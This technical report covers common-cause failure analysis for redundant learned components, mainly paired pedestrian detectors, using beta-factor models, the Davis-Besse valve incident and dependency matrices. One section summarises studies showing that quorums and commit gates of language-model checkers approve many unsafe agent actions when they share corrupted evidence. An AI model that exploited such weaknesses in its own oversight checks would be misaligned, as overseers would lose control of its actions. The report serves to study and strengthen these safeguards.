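# Common-cause failure analysis for redundant machine-learning components

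## Redundancy, common causes and how a learned channel is made

Common-cause failure analysis is a branch of safety engineering that estimates how often the duplicated parts of a system fail together from a shared cause. Engineers developed it for hardware, and the nuclear industry has led this work since the 1970s. It now also covers learned components, which are parts of a system whose behavior comes from training on data. In this report, they are mostly neural networks. A vehicle that uses two networks to detect pedestrians depends on the same assumption as a reactor that uses two pumps, that whatever disables one will usually leave the other working.

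### What duplication buys

Railway signaling and fire protection in nuclear plants typically use redundancy, as Govardhan Rao (2026) notes in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*. Failures in these systems can kill people, so designers add components that keep the function going when one breaks. They duplicate the channel, which is one complete path from sensor to output that can perform the safety function alone. In the simplest arrangement, "one out of two" (1oo2), the system works if at least one of its two channels works.

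A 1oo2 system therefore fails only when both channels fail on the same demand, a demand being one occasion on which someone needs the safety function. For channels A and B the probability of that is

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails).

The last factor is the conditional failure probability. If the channels fail independently, it equals B's ordinary failure probability, and two channels that each fail on one demand in a thousand fail together on one in a million. Adding a second copy then makes system failure a thousand times less likely, and few other design changes achieve this much with so few extra resources.

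Independence also greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured the safety of its first car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. In one of the paper's simplified examples, a vehicle has three sensors and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. If the sensors fail independently, these counts mean that the braking function should fail about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Supporting the same figure by testing only the system as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

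A hundredfold saving in test data depends partly on the assumption that camera, lidar and radar fail independently. Werling and colleagues make this assumption only for a first analysis, justify it by the sensors' different physical principles, and give a case where it breaks. Radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes struggle to tell a stationary object from the background, which makes it more likely that both miss it at once.

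Jones (2025) argues in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper, that no amount of redundancy can reduce a system's failure probability below the probability of the common cause. Jones adds that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, a fraction that reliability engineers call the beta factor. At that fraction, a common cause would disable both of the channels above on one demand in 10,000. The pair would then fail about a hundred times as often as the independent calculation gives, and adding a third identical channel would barely lower that rate.

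### Two valves at Davis-Besse

On June 9, 1985, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the main supply of water to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. An auxiliary system was meant to take over, but two of its motor-operated valves, normally open, closed by mistake and would not reopen, either automatically or on command from the control room. Other auxiliary equipment also failed, but the two valves alone were enough to keep water from both steam generators, according to *Bulletin 85-03* (1985) from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Both generators ran dry, according to the NRC's *Issue 125*, and pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose. The staff finally opened the valves by handwheel.

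The fault was in a switch setting. Each valve had a torque switch that stopped the motor when the load grew too high. Opening a closed valve takes a large force at first, so a second switch bypassed the torque switch at the start of the stroke. Maintenance staff at Davis-Besse set the bypass to end after 5 percent of the stroke, which they measured in turns of the handwheel. The plant's owner later found that 5 percent was too little to free the valve against a large pressure difference, and that the written procedure did not tell staff to add the turns that take up slack in the mechanism. On both valves the bypass ended too early, and the torque switch stopped the motor before the disc had left its seat.

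The owner then reproduced the failure. The valves opened properly when the pressure difference across them was low but stuck when it was high, so both would have passed a routine test at low pressure. A similar failure had occurred at the San Onofre plant in 1981, when badly set switches disabled both trains of the safety injection system. Staff had tested the valves at every refueling outage, but the tests were not required to include a pressure difference. A survey of 36 valves at four nuclear sites, cited by NRC, found the bypass switch wrongly set on 75 percent of them, though the agency warned that a wrong setting does not necessarily mean the valve is inoperable.

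### Root cause, coupling factor and cascade

Engineers have studied such events for about fifty years without agreeing on a definition, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The slides quote the general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, which defines common-cause failure as concurrent failures of two or more separate channels that lead to system failure. The road-vehicle standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), defines it as failures of two or more elements "resulting directly from a single specific event or root cause". Both definitions need a distinction that the arithmetic above does not make, because two channels can also fail on the same demand by chance, each for its own reason. A coincident failure is any failure of two or more channels on the same demand, and a common-cause failure is a coincident failure that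 results from one shared cause.

Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* divides a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the most basic cause of an item's failure whose correction would prevent a recurrence. The coupling factor is the property that exposes several items to the same root cause. At Davis-Besse, the root cause was a defective setting procedure, and the coupling factor was that staff had used that procedure on both valves. Analysts find coupling factors by looking for similarities between items, and other common ones are the same design, software, maintenance staff and location.

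Correcting a root cause helps against both single and joint failures, while weakening a coupling factor helps only against joint failures. Engineers usually try to weaken coupling through separation, which keeps channels physically, electrically or organizationally apart, or through diversity, which means building them differently. The choice depends on the coupling. For example, a concrete wall between the Davis-Besse valves would not have helped, because the wrong setting reached them through paperwork.

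Cascading failures look similar to common-cause failures from outside. In a cascade, one item's failure causes the next to fail, as when a pump stops, its load passes to a neighbor, and the neighbor burns out. The ISO definition of common-cause failure excludes such cases through the word "directly". Both kinds can still occur in one accident, and ISO allows a cascade to be the root cause of a common-cause failure. For example, a broken fan that overheats two processors starts a cascade from fan to processor, but it is also the common cause of both processors' failures.

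Cascading failures and common-cause failures are easy to confuse in learned components. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that pairs of AI agents failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. But in one arrangement, the first agent hands its work to the second, so a failure of the first spoils the second's input. This could make both fail even if they share no weakness. To stop a cascade, an engineer has to cut the path between the channels, but channels that fail from a common cause may have no such path between them.

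A "common mode" failure is a "common cause" failure in which the channels also fail in the same way, though many documents use the two terms loosely. The difference matters when a system compares its channels to detect faults. If two temperature sensors drift in different directions, the comparison will raise an alarm, but it will miss the fault if they drift together.

### How developers make a learned channel

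A hypothetical vehicle has two pedestrian detectors, both neural networks. Channel A takes camera images as input, and channel B takes lidar range images. Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, and each pixel of a range image stores a distance instead of a color. The vehicle brakes if either channel reports a pedestrian in its path, which makes the pair a 1oo2 system. A false detection by either channel therefore makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily. The developers fine-tuned both networks from the same pretrained backbone, bought the labels for both from one vendor working under one guideline, and compiled both with the same toolchain, the software that trains, converts, compresses, compiles and runs a network.

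Channels A and B each have their own sensor and network. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) uses a similar pair as an example, in which one sensor's algorithm has trouble with hidden or small objects and the other's has trouble with dense traffic and distance. Whether the weaknesses of A and B differ as much depends on steps that a block diagram doesn't show. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists nineteen steps in the life of a machine-learning model, from defining the problem to decommissioning. The channels can come to share a weakness at the first step. If the written requirements omit people in wheelchairs, nobody will collect data on them for either channel.

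**Data collection.** If one fleet of test vehicles records both the camera and the lidar data, A and B learn from the same streets, seasons and times of day, and anything the fleet never encountered is missing from both training sets. Werling and colleagues give an example architecture from BMW in which the radar, lidar and camera channels learn from independent datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely. Safety work more commonly separates the data for checking a model from the data for training it, as in the process that *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes. This keeps the test of channel A independent of its training, but A and B remain as closely coupled as before.

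**Labeling.** People then mark every pedestrian in the recordings, following a guideline on whether to include cases such as a person mostly hidden behind a parked car or someone on a scooter. The networks are trained with these marks as the truth. If both channels use the same guideline, a gap in it trains both networks to ignore the same people, however different their sensors are. Using one vendor for both can also introduce the same habits and misreadings into both sets of labels.

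**The pretrained backbone.** Developers usually build a detector from a backbone, a network already trained on a large body of general data, and reuse its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A range image is a grid of pixels like a photograph, so channels A and B can both start from the same backbone. If they do, they also start with the same blind spots.

**Fine-tuning.** Further training on the labeled pedestrian data adjusts the weights to the task. This makes the channels less alike, since A learns from camera images and B from range images, but how much less alike has to be measured. They may still share the network design, the training code, and the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. A shared loss function that gives little weight to small, distant pedestrians does so in the training of both channels.

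**Compression and compilation.** The finished network is usually too large or too slow for the computer in a vehicle. Developers compress it, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the vehicle's chip. The vehicle therefore runs a re-implementation of the trained network. Aviation treats this re-implementation as a separate development cycle. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) explains that, under the draft standard ED-324, developers first train and verify a model, then rebuild it for its target hardware and software while preserving its behavior. If A and B share a toolchain, a single faulty rounding routine can alter both networks after training, and differences in their sensors and datasets do not protect against this. Werling and colleagues therefore require developers to analyze the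 training and evaluation tools for errors and to take further measures to prevent such errors from causing harm in the vehicle.

**Deployment behind a sensor.** In the vehicle, each network depends on its sensor's output, and the channels may share a power supply, a clock, a processor and a calibration (the stored position and orientation of each sensor). Software that combines sensors often assumes that they degrade independently. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts this assumption for isolated conditions such as low sun, which blinds a camera but does not affect radar. The assumption can fail when software freezes or delays the images before they are combined, or when calibration is wrong, because positions then shift while each sensor still appears healthy. Developers also keep monitoring and updating the networks after deployment, and one batch of new training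 data can introduce the same new mistake into both.

A trained network with fixed weights fails in the same way each time it receives the same input. The randomness comes from which inputs arrive, such as which pedestrian steps out, in what clothes and in what light.

The valves at Davis-Besse had a similar fault, which had no effect until the pressure rose. For A and B, the corresponding condition is the scene in front of the vehicle, which both channels face at once. Werling and colleagues therefore count the driving scenario as one of the common causes and estimate each sensor channel's performance separately for each scenario. This keeps an average over easier scenarios from hiding poor performance on a stationary object, which may be difficult for several sensors.

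## Defining the channels, the demands and the failures to be counted

The share of channel A's failures on which channel B also fails depends on how the engineer defines a demand and a failure. The same test recordings can give a figure of 4 percent or 20 percent.

### Frames, objects and encounters

A camera or lidar delivers many images, or frames, per second, and the frame is the easiest unit to count. Suppose a test vehicle meets 1,000 pedestrians, one at a time, and records each for five seconds at ten frames per second. Channel A misses 20 of them for the full five seconds, and channel B also misses four of those 20 throughout. B therefore fails in 20 percent of the encounters in which A fails. But A also misses other pedestrians for single frames, 4,000 frames in all, and B detects the pedestrian in every one of those. A then has 5,000 failed frames, and B fails in 200 of them, or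 4 percent. The percentage is lower by frame because most of A's failed frames are brief misses that would not delay braking, rather than part of the long misses that could kill someone.

Consecutive frames are also nearly copies of each other. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, show a detector that missed a car in its own lane for about 16 seconds. The dataset has ten labeled frames per second, so counting frames would give about 160 failures, although there was one car and probably one cause. Confidence intervals that treated those failures as independent would be far too narrow. Kaul and colleagues instead join the frames into one error and score it once.

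Scoring whole images hides which objects both channels missed. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) gives the example of an image containing a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Both detectors fail when the image is scored as a whole, so the share of inputs that at least one of them got right is zero. That share is two thirds when each object is scored separately, and the dog is the only shared failure. Detectors make some small error in most images of a busy street, so image scoring can make almost any two of them look closely coupled.

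The object score that Nagao and Machida propose calculates the share of common errors in each image, then averages these shares over images. A pedestrian whom both detectors miss therefore counts ten times as much when alone in the image as when one of ten objects. This is a drawback for safety work, where a count of demands should give every missed pedestrian the same weight.

The encounter fits the definition of a demand best. For A and B, an encounter could begin when a pedestrian comes close enough that the vehicle may have to brake, and end when their paths can no longer cross. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) define hazards similarly in *The missing link*, pairing a driving situation, such as waiting to turn left across traffic, with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash.

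### When a miss counts as a failure

To score a detection, test software must match it to a labeled pedestrian. A common rule divides the area shared by the detected and labeled boxes by the total area they cover, and accepts the match if the result is above a threshold, often 0.5. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side scores exactly 0.5. For a pedestrian 60 centimeters wide, a sideways error of slightly more than 20 centimeters counts as a miss, even though the vehicle would brake just the same. The KITTI driving benchmark uses overlap and the nuScenes benchmark uses distance, but *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out that both measures may fail to reflect how dangerous a particular error is.

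A strict overlap threshold can create coincident failures. If a test label puts one box around a parent and a stroller, and both networks outline only the parent, the software may record a miss for both channels even though both detected the parent.

An error's effect on safety also depends on the object's distance and direction. Kaul and colleagues note that standard metrics penalize a detector equally for missing a parked car 50 meters away in the next lane and a car 10 meters ahead on a collision course. They estimated how hard the vehicle would have to brake or steer because of each error. On two large datasets, 65 to 93 percent of errors fell below their thresholds for concern. This result depends on the thresholds they chose, and their collision check ignores lanes and traffic rules, but it suggests that most errors in a raw count have little effect on safety.

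The remaining errors can be serious even when the averages look tolerable. In one KITTI scene, a detector found five of nine objects and made no false detections. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives this result a safety score of zero because one of the missed objects was a cyclist at risk of being hit. Filtering by danger can raise or lower the estimated conditional failure probability for A and B. It will fall if the two channels mostly share misses of distant pedestrians and rise if they mostly share misses of near ones.

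A miss must also last long enough to do harm. In a case described in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the software that follows objects from frame to frame tolerates eight consecutive misses of a stopped car but drops the car after the ninth, and five more misses lead to a crash. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found in simulations that the length of gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that, in simulated highway driving, losing the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking and led to collisions in 27.3 percent of runs.

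The frame error rate alone does not determine how often long gaps occur. If a detector misses 10 percent of frames independently, the probability of fourteen misses in a row is one in 100 trillion. Salay and colleagues accept independence for errors caused by rain or snow, but not for errors caused by a car's reflective surface, which is still there in the next frame. With such a surface, fourteen misses in a row may be almost as likely as one miss.

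With two channels, the timing of the misses also matters. Suppose A misses a pedestrian for fourteen frames and then recovers, and B misses the same pedestrian for the next fourteen. Each channel has failed on this demand by its own criterion, so the tally shows a coincident failure. Yet one channel was always detecting the pedestrian, and a vehicle with 1oo2 voting would have braked. Engineers should therefore record when each miss occurs and score the combined output as well as the separate channels.

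### How the voting rule trades misses for false alarms

Under the 1oo2 rule, a report from either channel makes the vehicle brake. Under a "two out of two" (2oo2) rule, the vehicle would brake only if both channels reported a pedestrian. A false detection by one channel would then have no effect, but a miss by either channel would cause the system to miss the pedestrian. Nagao and Machida call the two rules affirmative and unanimous. They also describe a consensus rule, which accepts an object if at least half of the detectors report it. With two detectors, this is the same as the affirmative rule.

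Suppose each channel misses 1 percent of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of empty stretches of road. The table compares independent errors with the case where channel B also makes 20 percent of channel A's errors.

| Rule | Errors of A and B | Pedestrians missed | Stretches with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | independent | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 1oo2 | 20% coincide | 0.20% | 1.80% |
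| 2oo2 | independent | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 2oo2 | 20% coincide | 1.80% | 0.20% |

Under 1oo2, dependence between the channels makes missed pedestrians 20 times as common but slightly reduces false alarms, because some of the two channels' false alarms now occur together. The two kinds of error need separate counts and denominators, since a miss requires a pedestrian while a false alarm can happen on any stretch of road.

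False alarms can also cause unnecessary braking. One phantom object in the data of Kaul and colleagues lasted 19 seconds, and they estimate that braking for it would have slowed the vehicle by about 26 kilometers per hour. In simulations for *The Safety Shell* (2023), a ghost object that affected only the second channel caused severe braking in two of the architectures tested and made automated driving less available. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues found that a single false brake signal stopped their automated golf cart completely. They proposed having the cart react only to several brake signals in a row. This would suppress isolated false alarms but also delay braking for a real pedestrian, so the engineer would have to shorten the longest miss that the failure criterion allows.

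The name of a voting rule can mislead unless the report states what the channels are voting on. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, describe a design that lets a vehicle drive only where both of its channels report free space. This rule looks like 2oo2 because both channels must agree that the road is free, but for obstacles it is 1oo2 because either channel can veto the path. Fu and colleagues also explain that simple majority voting suits diverse channels badly because two sound channels can give different outputs, for example when one plans to pass a parked van and the other plans to wait behind it.

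### Coincident failures and identical failures

As with the drifting temperature sensors, comparing two channels exposes a coincident failure only if their wrong answers differ. If a pedestrian were in the road, the comparison would raise an alarm if A reported a signpost and B a parked bicycle, but not if both reported an empty road, which would be an identical failure. Bloomfield and colleagues cite character-recognition research from the 1990s that found the benefit of diversity depends on whether channels fail together and whether those failures are identical.

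The form of the output affects how many coincident failures are identical. Channels A and B output only yes or no for whether a pedestrian is in the path, so when both miss a pedestrian, their outputs match and comparing them cannot reveal the error. If the channels also report the class and position of every object, their wrong outputs can differ in more ways.

An alarm does not show which channel is right. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) tests pairs of neural networks that return either an agreed answer or "undecided". An agreed answer can still be false, and only a later check against the correct labels finds the error. When two channels disagree, the system needs a third channel, a reason to trust one channel more, or a safe state, such as standing still. The golf cart used the second option, relying on the lidar's distance measurement and using the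 stereo camera as a check.

Two products of the same misunderstanding are likely to fail in the same way. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) discusses AI agents that write both a program and its tests. If an agent misreads the specification, the program passes the tests and both are wrong. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* recounts an experiment in which agreement was a poor sign of correctness. Three conventional machine-learning models classified network intrusions and hospital readmissions, and 57.2 percent of the errors occurred while the models agreed, so comparing their outputs would have missed more than half of the errors.

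### A dependency matrix for channels A and B

Listing what could make the channels fail together starts with defining where each channel begins and ends. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) describes three arrangements: several networks can read one sensor, one network can combine all sensors, or each sensor can have its own network. A vehicle with one network that combines camera and lidar data has two sensors but only one channel. Channels A and B both end at the report of a pedestrian.

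A dependency matrix has a column for each channel and a row for each item that the channels might share. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) suggests several of the rows. It proposes that redundant learned components differ either in their inputs or in their model, training data and development team.

| Item | Channel A | Channel B |
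|---|---|---|
| Street scene, weather and light | same | same |
| Written requirements | same | same |
| Sensor | camera | lidar |
| Vehicles that recorded the training data | unknown | unknown |
| Labeling guideline and vendor | guideline 1, vendor 1 | guideline 1, vendor 1 |
| Pretrained backbone | backbone 1 | backbone 1 |
| Development team | unknown | unknown |
| Toolchain | toolchain 1 | toolchain 1 |
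| Processor, power supply and clock | unknown | unknown |
| Brake controller and brakes | same | same |

Each row with matching entries identifies a possible coupling factor, through which one fault could reach both channels. Testing or analysis is needed to determine how often such a fault would make both fail.

The top and bottom rows are easy to forget because they lie outside both channels. If the requirements omit a group of people, the test set may omit them too, and the count of coincident failures for that group will then be zero. Comparing A with B also won't reveal brake failures, since both channels may have detected the pedestrian correctly. Fu and colleagues likewise draw the steering and acceleration hardware outside the channels, as equipment that all of them share. The analyst has to estimate the probability of such failures separately and add it to the probability of a joint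 miss.

### Epistemic fault domains

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, apply similar reasoning to groups of language-model agents that vote on risky actions, such as deleting a copy of a database. They define an "epistemic fault domain" as the set of agents that one fault in the underlying evidence or tools can reach. They look for the smallest number of faults that can reach enough agents to approve an action. If an action needs three votes out of five, and one outdated data feed reaches three of the agents, the smallest number of faults is one.

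A and B must both fail for the vehicle to overlook a pedestrian, and a single fault in their shared backbone can make both fail, so the count is again one. It would be two if the channels shared nothing. The count can be too high, however, if the rows of the matrix omit a shared dependency. For example, two agents that query different interfaces seem to need two separate faults, but one is enough if both interfaces read the same database. He and Yu therefore treat unknown dependencies as shared, which would turn every "unknown" in the matrix above into a match.

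They also prove that adding voters never raises the number if the required approvals stay the same, because the original voters can still approve the action by themselves. Adding a third pedestrian detector can raise it, because all three would then have to miss the pedestrian, but it would not help if all three used the same faulty backbone.

He and Yu simulated votes in which two approvals out of three were enough to allow an action and a fault had corrupted some of the evidence. When the voters shared evidence, three different models approved 96.8 percent of unsafe actions, and three copies of one model approved 97.3 percent. Three copies with separate evidence approved 6.7 percent. But the "models" were random processes that He and Yu programmed to fail when their evidence was corrupt, so these figures illustrate the theory rather than test it.

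Experiments with real language models give it some support. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged true social-media posts to suggest rumors that the posts did not establish. In one case, a count of 13 people appeared near reports of hostages, and agents concluded there were 13 hostages. Twelve of 14 models accepted more than 65 percent of the rumors, and acceptance stayed above 50 percent when five runs of the same model voted. Hu and colleagues did not mix models in one vote, but if two models each accept 65 percent of the same set of rumors, the rumors that both accept must make up at least 30 percent of the set, however different the models are.

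Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, varied the model and the evidence separately. An agent proposed an action, and two language-model checks both had to approve it. The table gives the share of 849 unsafe proposals that passed.

| | Both checks use the same source | One check uses an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
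| Different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source helped more than three times as much as changing the model. It helped most when the shared source was out of date. In that case, an independent source cut the approval rate for two different models from 81.7 to 7.3 percent. When every source was out of date, 41.4 percent of unsafe proposals passed even with different models and sources.

Separate evidence protects a system only if the model that receives it can use it. Zheng and colleagues checked answers with small models of about 4 billion parameters each, and the advantage of independent evidence disappeared on questions about financial tables. One model rejected every answer. The other approved 17 percent of the wrong answers when it read the corrupted table and 20 percent when it read a correct one.

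## The beta-factor model and what it assumes

Engineers usually express the dependence between redundant channels as the beta factor (β), the fraction of a channel's failures that are common-cause failures. K. N. Fleming introduced the model for nuclear safety studies in 1974 according to Govardhan Rao, or 1975 according to Rausand and Lundteigen. Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues later set out the wider family of techniques for the US nuclear regulator in *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989). The beta-factor model remains the most widely used of them, and Govardhan Rao's literature review found 20 variants.

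### The equations

Suppose a component fails at a rate λ, measured in failures per hour. The model splits this rate into two parts:

common-cause rate = βλ

independent rate = (1 − β)λ

For equipment that waits for a demand, p, the probability that a channel fails on a demand, takes the place of λ. A 1oo2 system then fails if a common cause disables both channels or if each fails for its own reason:

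P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If two pumps each fail to start on one demand in 1,000 and β is 5 percent, the common-cause term is 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the independent term is 0.00095², or about 0.09 × 10⁻⁵. The total is 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about one joint failure in 20,000 demands, compared with one in a million if the pumps failed independently. The common-cause term makes up 98 percent of that total, so making each pump ten times more reliable while β stays the same makes joint failures only about ten times rarer, rather than a hundred times.

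Hardware faults often stay hidden until a periodic test reveals them. For two identical channels and a time τ between tests, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability of a joint failure on demand as

[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

The common-cause term contains τ/2 because a fault that appears at a random time stays hidden for half the interval on average. The independent term is a third larger than the square of one channel's average unavailability because both channels are most likely to be broken late in the interval. With the pumps' figures, the total is still 5.1 × 10⁻⁵.

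β need not cover every shared cause. In an example from the same slides, two pressure sensors share a pipe connection that can clog, and staff can miscalibrate both. The analyst gives each of these causes its own entry and probability, and uses β for the causes that remain. For the pedestrian detectors A and B, the loss of a shared power supply would get its own entry in the same way.

A change in β does not always reflect a change in safety. Rausand criticizes the beta-factor model for holding the total failure rate fixed, so that lowering β raises the independent failure rate. Suppose each of two channels fails 100 times in 100,000 demands, and 50 of these failures are shared. Removing the shared cause leaves each channel with 50 failures. An analyst who sets β to zero but keeps the old channel failure probability p will still use 100 failures, and will calculate a joint failure probability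 four times too high. The C-factor model avoids this error by defining the common-cause rate as a fraction of the independent rate.

β can also rise while the joint failure probability stays the same. If 20 of each channel's 100 failures are shared and the developers correct 50 of the unshared ones in each channel, β rises from 20 to 40 percent. Anyone who reports β should therefore also report p and the joint failure probability.

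### From β to quantities that tests can measure

Test recordings show how often channels fail together, but not always why. To connect β to such counts, let each channel have a failure indicator that equals 1 when it fails and 0 when it works. If both channels fail with probability p, each indicator has the variance p(1 − p), and their covariance is P(both fail) − p². The error correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the variance, so

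P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Dividing by p, the probability that A fails, gives the conditional failure probability:

P(B fails | A fails) = p + ρ(1 − p)

Dividing the beta-factor equation by p gives the same quantity in terms of β:

P(B fails | A fails) ≈ β + (1 − β)²p

When p is small, the terms that contain it are close to zero, so all three measures are nearly equal. For the pumps, β is 5 percent, ρ is 5.0 percent and the conditional failure probability is 5.1 percent. If channels A and B rarely miss a pedestrian, an engineer can therefore estimate β from the share of A's misses that B also makes.

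The measures diverge when failures are common, as they are on many machine-learning benchmarks. Suppose two image classifiers each get 20 percent of images wrong, and the second is wrong on 30 percent of the images that the first gets wrong. Then ρ is 12.5 percent and β is about 16 percent. Independent classifiers would have a conditional failure probability of 20 percent, so chance accounts for most of the 30 percent.

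When failures are rare, chance accounts for very few joint failures. The two pumps would fail together about 5.1 times in 100,000 demands, and independent faults would account for only 0.09 of the 5.1. A high count of coincident failures is therefore good evidence of dependence, though it does not identify the coupling factor. β also cannot describe channels that tend to fail on different demands. Rausand gives the example of two machines that heat each other, so that one runs cooler and fails less often while the other is down. Here ρ is negative, but β cannot go below zero.

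### Three or more channels

In the beta-factor model, a common cause always disables every channel. The common-cause term is therefore the same for a 1oo3 system, which works if any one of three channels works, and a 2oo3 system, which needs two. Other models relax this assumption but need more parameters.

The alpha-factor model has one parameter for each size of failure event. Rausand defines αₖ as the fraction of failure events in a group that involve exactly k items because of a common cause, and estimates it from event counts. If three channels produce 90 single failures, seven double failures and three triple failures, the alpha factors are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. These 100 events contain 113 channel failures, 23 of them in joint events, so β is about 20 percent. The beta-factor model would then put the common-cause failure probability at 0.20p for both 1oo3 and 2oo3 voting, where p is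 the failure probability of one channel. The event counts give 0.08p for the failure of all three channels, which causes a 1oo3 system to fail, and 0.27p for the failure of at least two, which causes a 2oo3 system to fail. The beta-factor model therefore overestimates the probability for the 1oo3 system and underestimates it for the 2oo3 system.

Alpha factors are fractions of failure events, whereas β is a fraction of channel failures. If five out of 100 failure events in a pair are double failures, α₂ is 5 percent but β is 9.5 percent, because those five events account for 10 of the 105 channel failures.

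The binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, describes shocks that strike the whole group. Each channel fails in a shock with the same probability, independently of the others. In an example from Rausand and Lundteigen, shocks occur once every 100,000 hours on average, each of three channels fails in a shock with probability 0.2, and staff test the system once a year. A shock disables all three with probability 0.008 and at least two with probability 0.104. With independent faults included, the 1oo3 system fails on about 0.04 percent of demands and the 2oo3 system on about 0.65 percent.

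The shock rate is hard to estimate because the analyst must also know about shocks that broke nothing, and hardware maintenance records rarely include them. This may be less of a problem for pedestrian detectors, because test drives also record the demands on which every channel worked. But this only helps if the engineer can define a shock, such as heavy spray from a truck, without looking at the results.

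In the multiple-beta model, β is the probability that a particular second channel fails once one has failed, and β₂ is the probability that a third then fails too. The common-cause failure probability is β₂βp for a 1oo3 system and (3 − 2β₂)βp for a 2oo3 system. The 2013 version of the Norwegian PDS method, a reliability method for safety systems in the oil and gas industry, sets β₂ to 0.5 by expert judgment. With that value, a 1oo3 system is half as likely as a 1oo2 system to fail from a common cause, and a 2oo3 system is twice as likely.

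None of these models improves on β for a two-channel system such as A and B. With three or more channels, the alpha-factor model is worth using if the records contain enough double and triple failures to estimate its extra parameters. The binomial model suits causes that an engineer can observe even when nothing fails, and the multiple-beta model suits cases where data exist only for pairs. In their usual forms, all three treat the channels as interchangeable. If a third detector used radar, the camera and lidar might fail together more often than the camera and radar, and the engineer would have to count each pair's joint failures separately.

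### Testing the assumptions on learned channels

Fleming's model was for identical channels with equal failure rates. Suppose instead that channel A misses one pedestrian in 100, channel B misses one in 1,000, and A misses everyone B misses. B then fails on 10 percent of A's failures, while A fails on all of B's, so no single β gives the shared fraction of failures for both channels. The correlation between their failures, ρ, is 0.31.

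Rausand and Lundteigen suggest using the geometric mean of the failure rates, but warn that the result may be unrealistic if the rates differ by more than about a factor of ten. For example, if A failed on one demand in ten and B on one in 10,000, the geometric mean would be 0.0032. With a β of 10 percent, the pair would fail together on 3.2 demands in 10,000, which is impossible because B fails only once in 10,000. For unequal detectors, estimating the joint failure probability directly is safer, as is stating which channel's failures form the denominator.

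The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every channel. A flood can stop every pump in a room, but a shared weakness in training data rarely makes all channels fail on the same inputs. Suppose the training sets for channels A and B both lack people in wheelchairs, and each channel misses half of them, independently of the other. Both channels miss a quarter of these people, and exactly one channel misses another half. The model treats the single misses as independent failures, even though they have the same origin as the joint misses. With two channels, this does no harm if the engineer estimates β from actual joint failures. But if someone reviews the causes of A's failures and assigns every miss of a wheelchair user to β, the estimate will be too high, because B detects half of the wheelchair users whom A misses.

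**A stable rate.** Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010) point out in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* that a constant failure rate may already be a simplification for some hardware. A network with fixed weights does not wear out, but its failure probability changes with the mix of demands. Suppose networks A and B each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 in clear air and one in 100 in fog, and B shares 5 percent of A's misses in clear air and 30 percent in fog. If 1 percent of encounters happen in fog, B shares 7 percent of A's misses overall. If 10 percent happen in fog, B shares 18 percent, and the same two networks' joint misses rise from 8 to about 35 in 100,000 encounters.

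The formula for periodic tests does not apply to such failures either. A technician who finds a stuck valve can repair it and start the next interval with a working valve, but passing an annual test does not remove a network's blind spots.

Analysts often take β from a handbook, which assumes that the value carries over to similar equipment at other installations. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) at SINTEF, a Norwegian research organization, tested this assumption in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, looking for dangerous failures that automatic self-tests had missed, and checked which of those failures shared a cause.

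| Equipment | Dangerous hidden failures | Of these, in common-cause events | Earlier β | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
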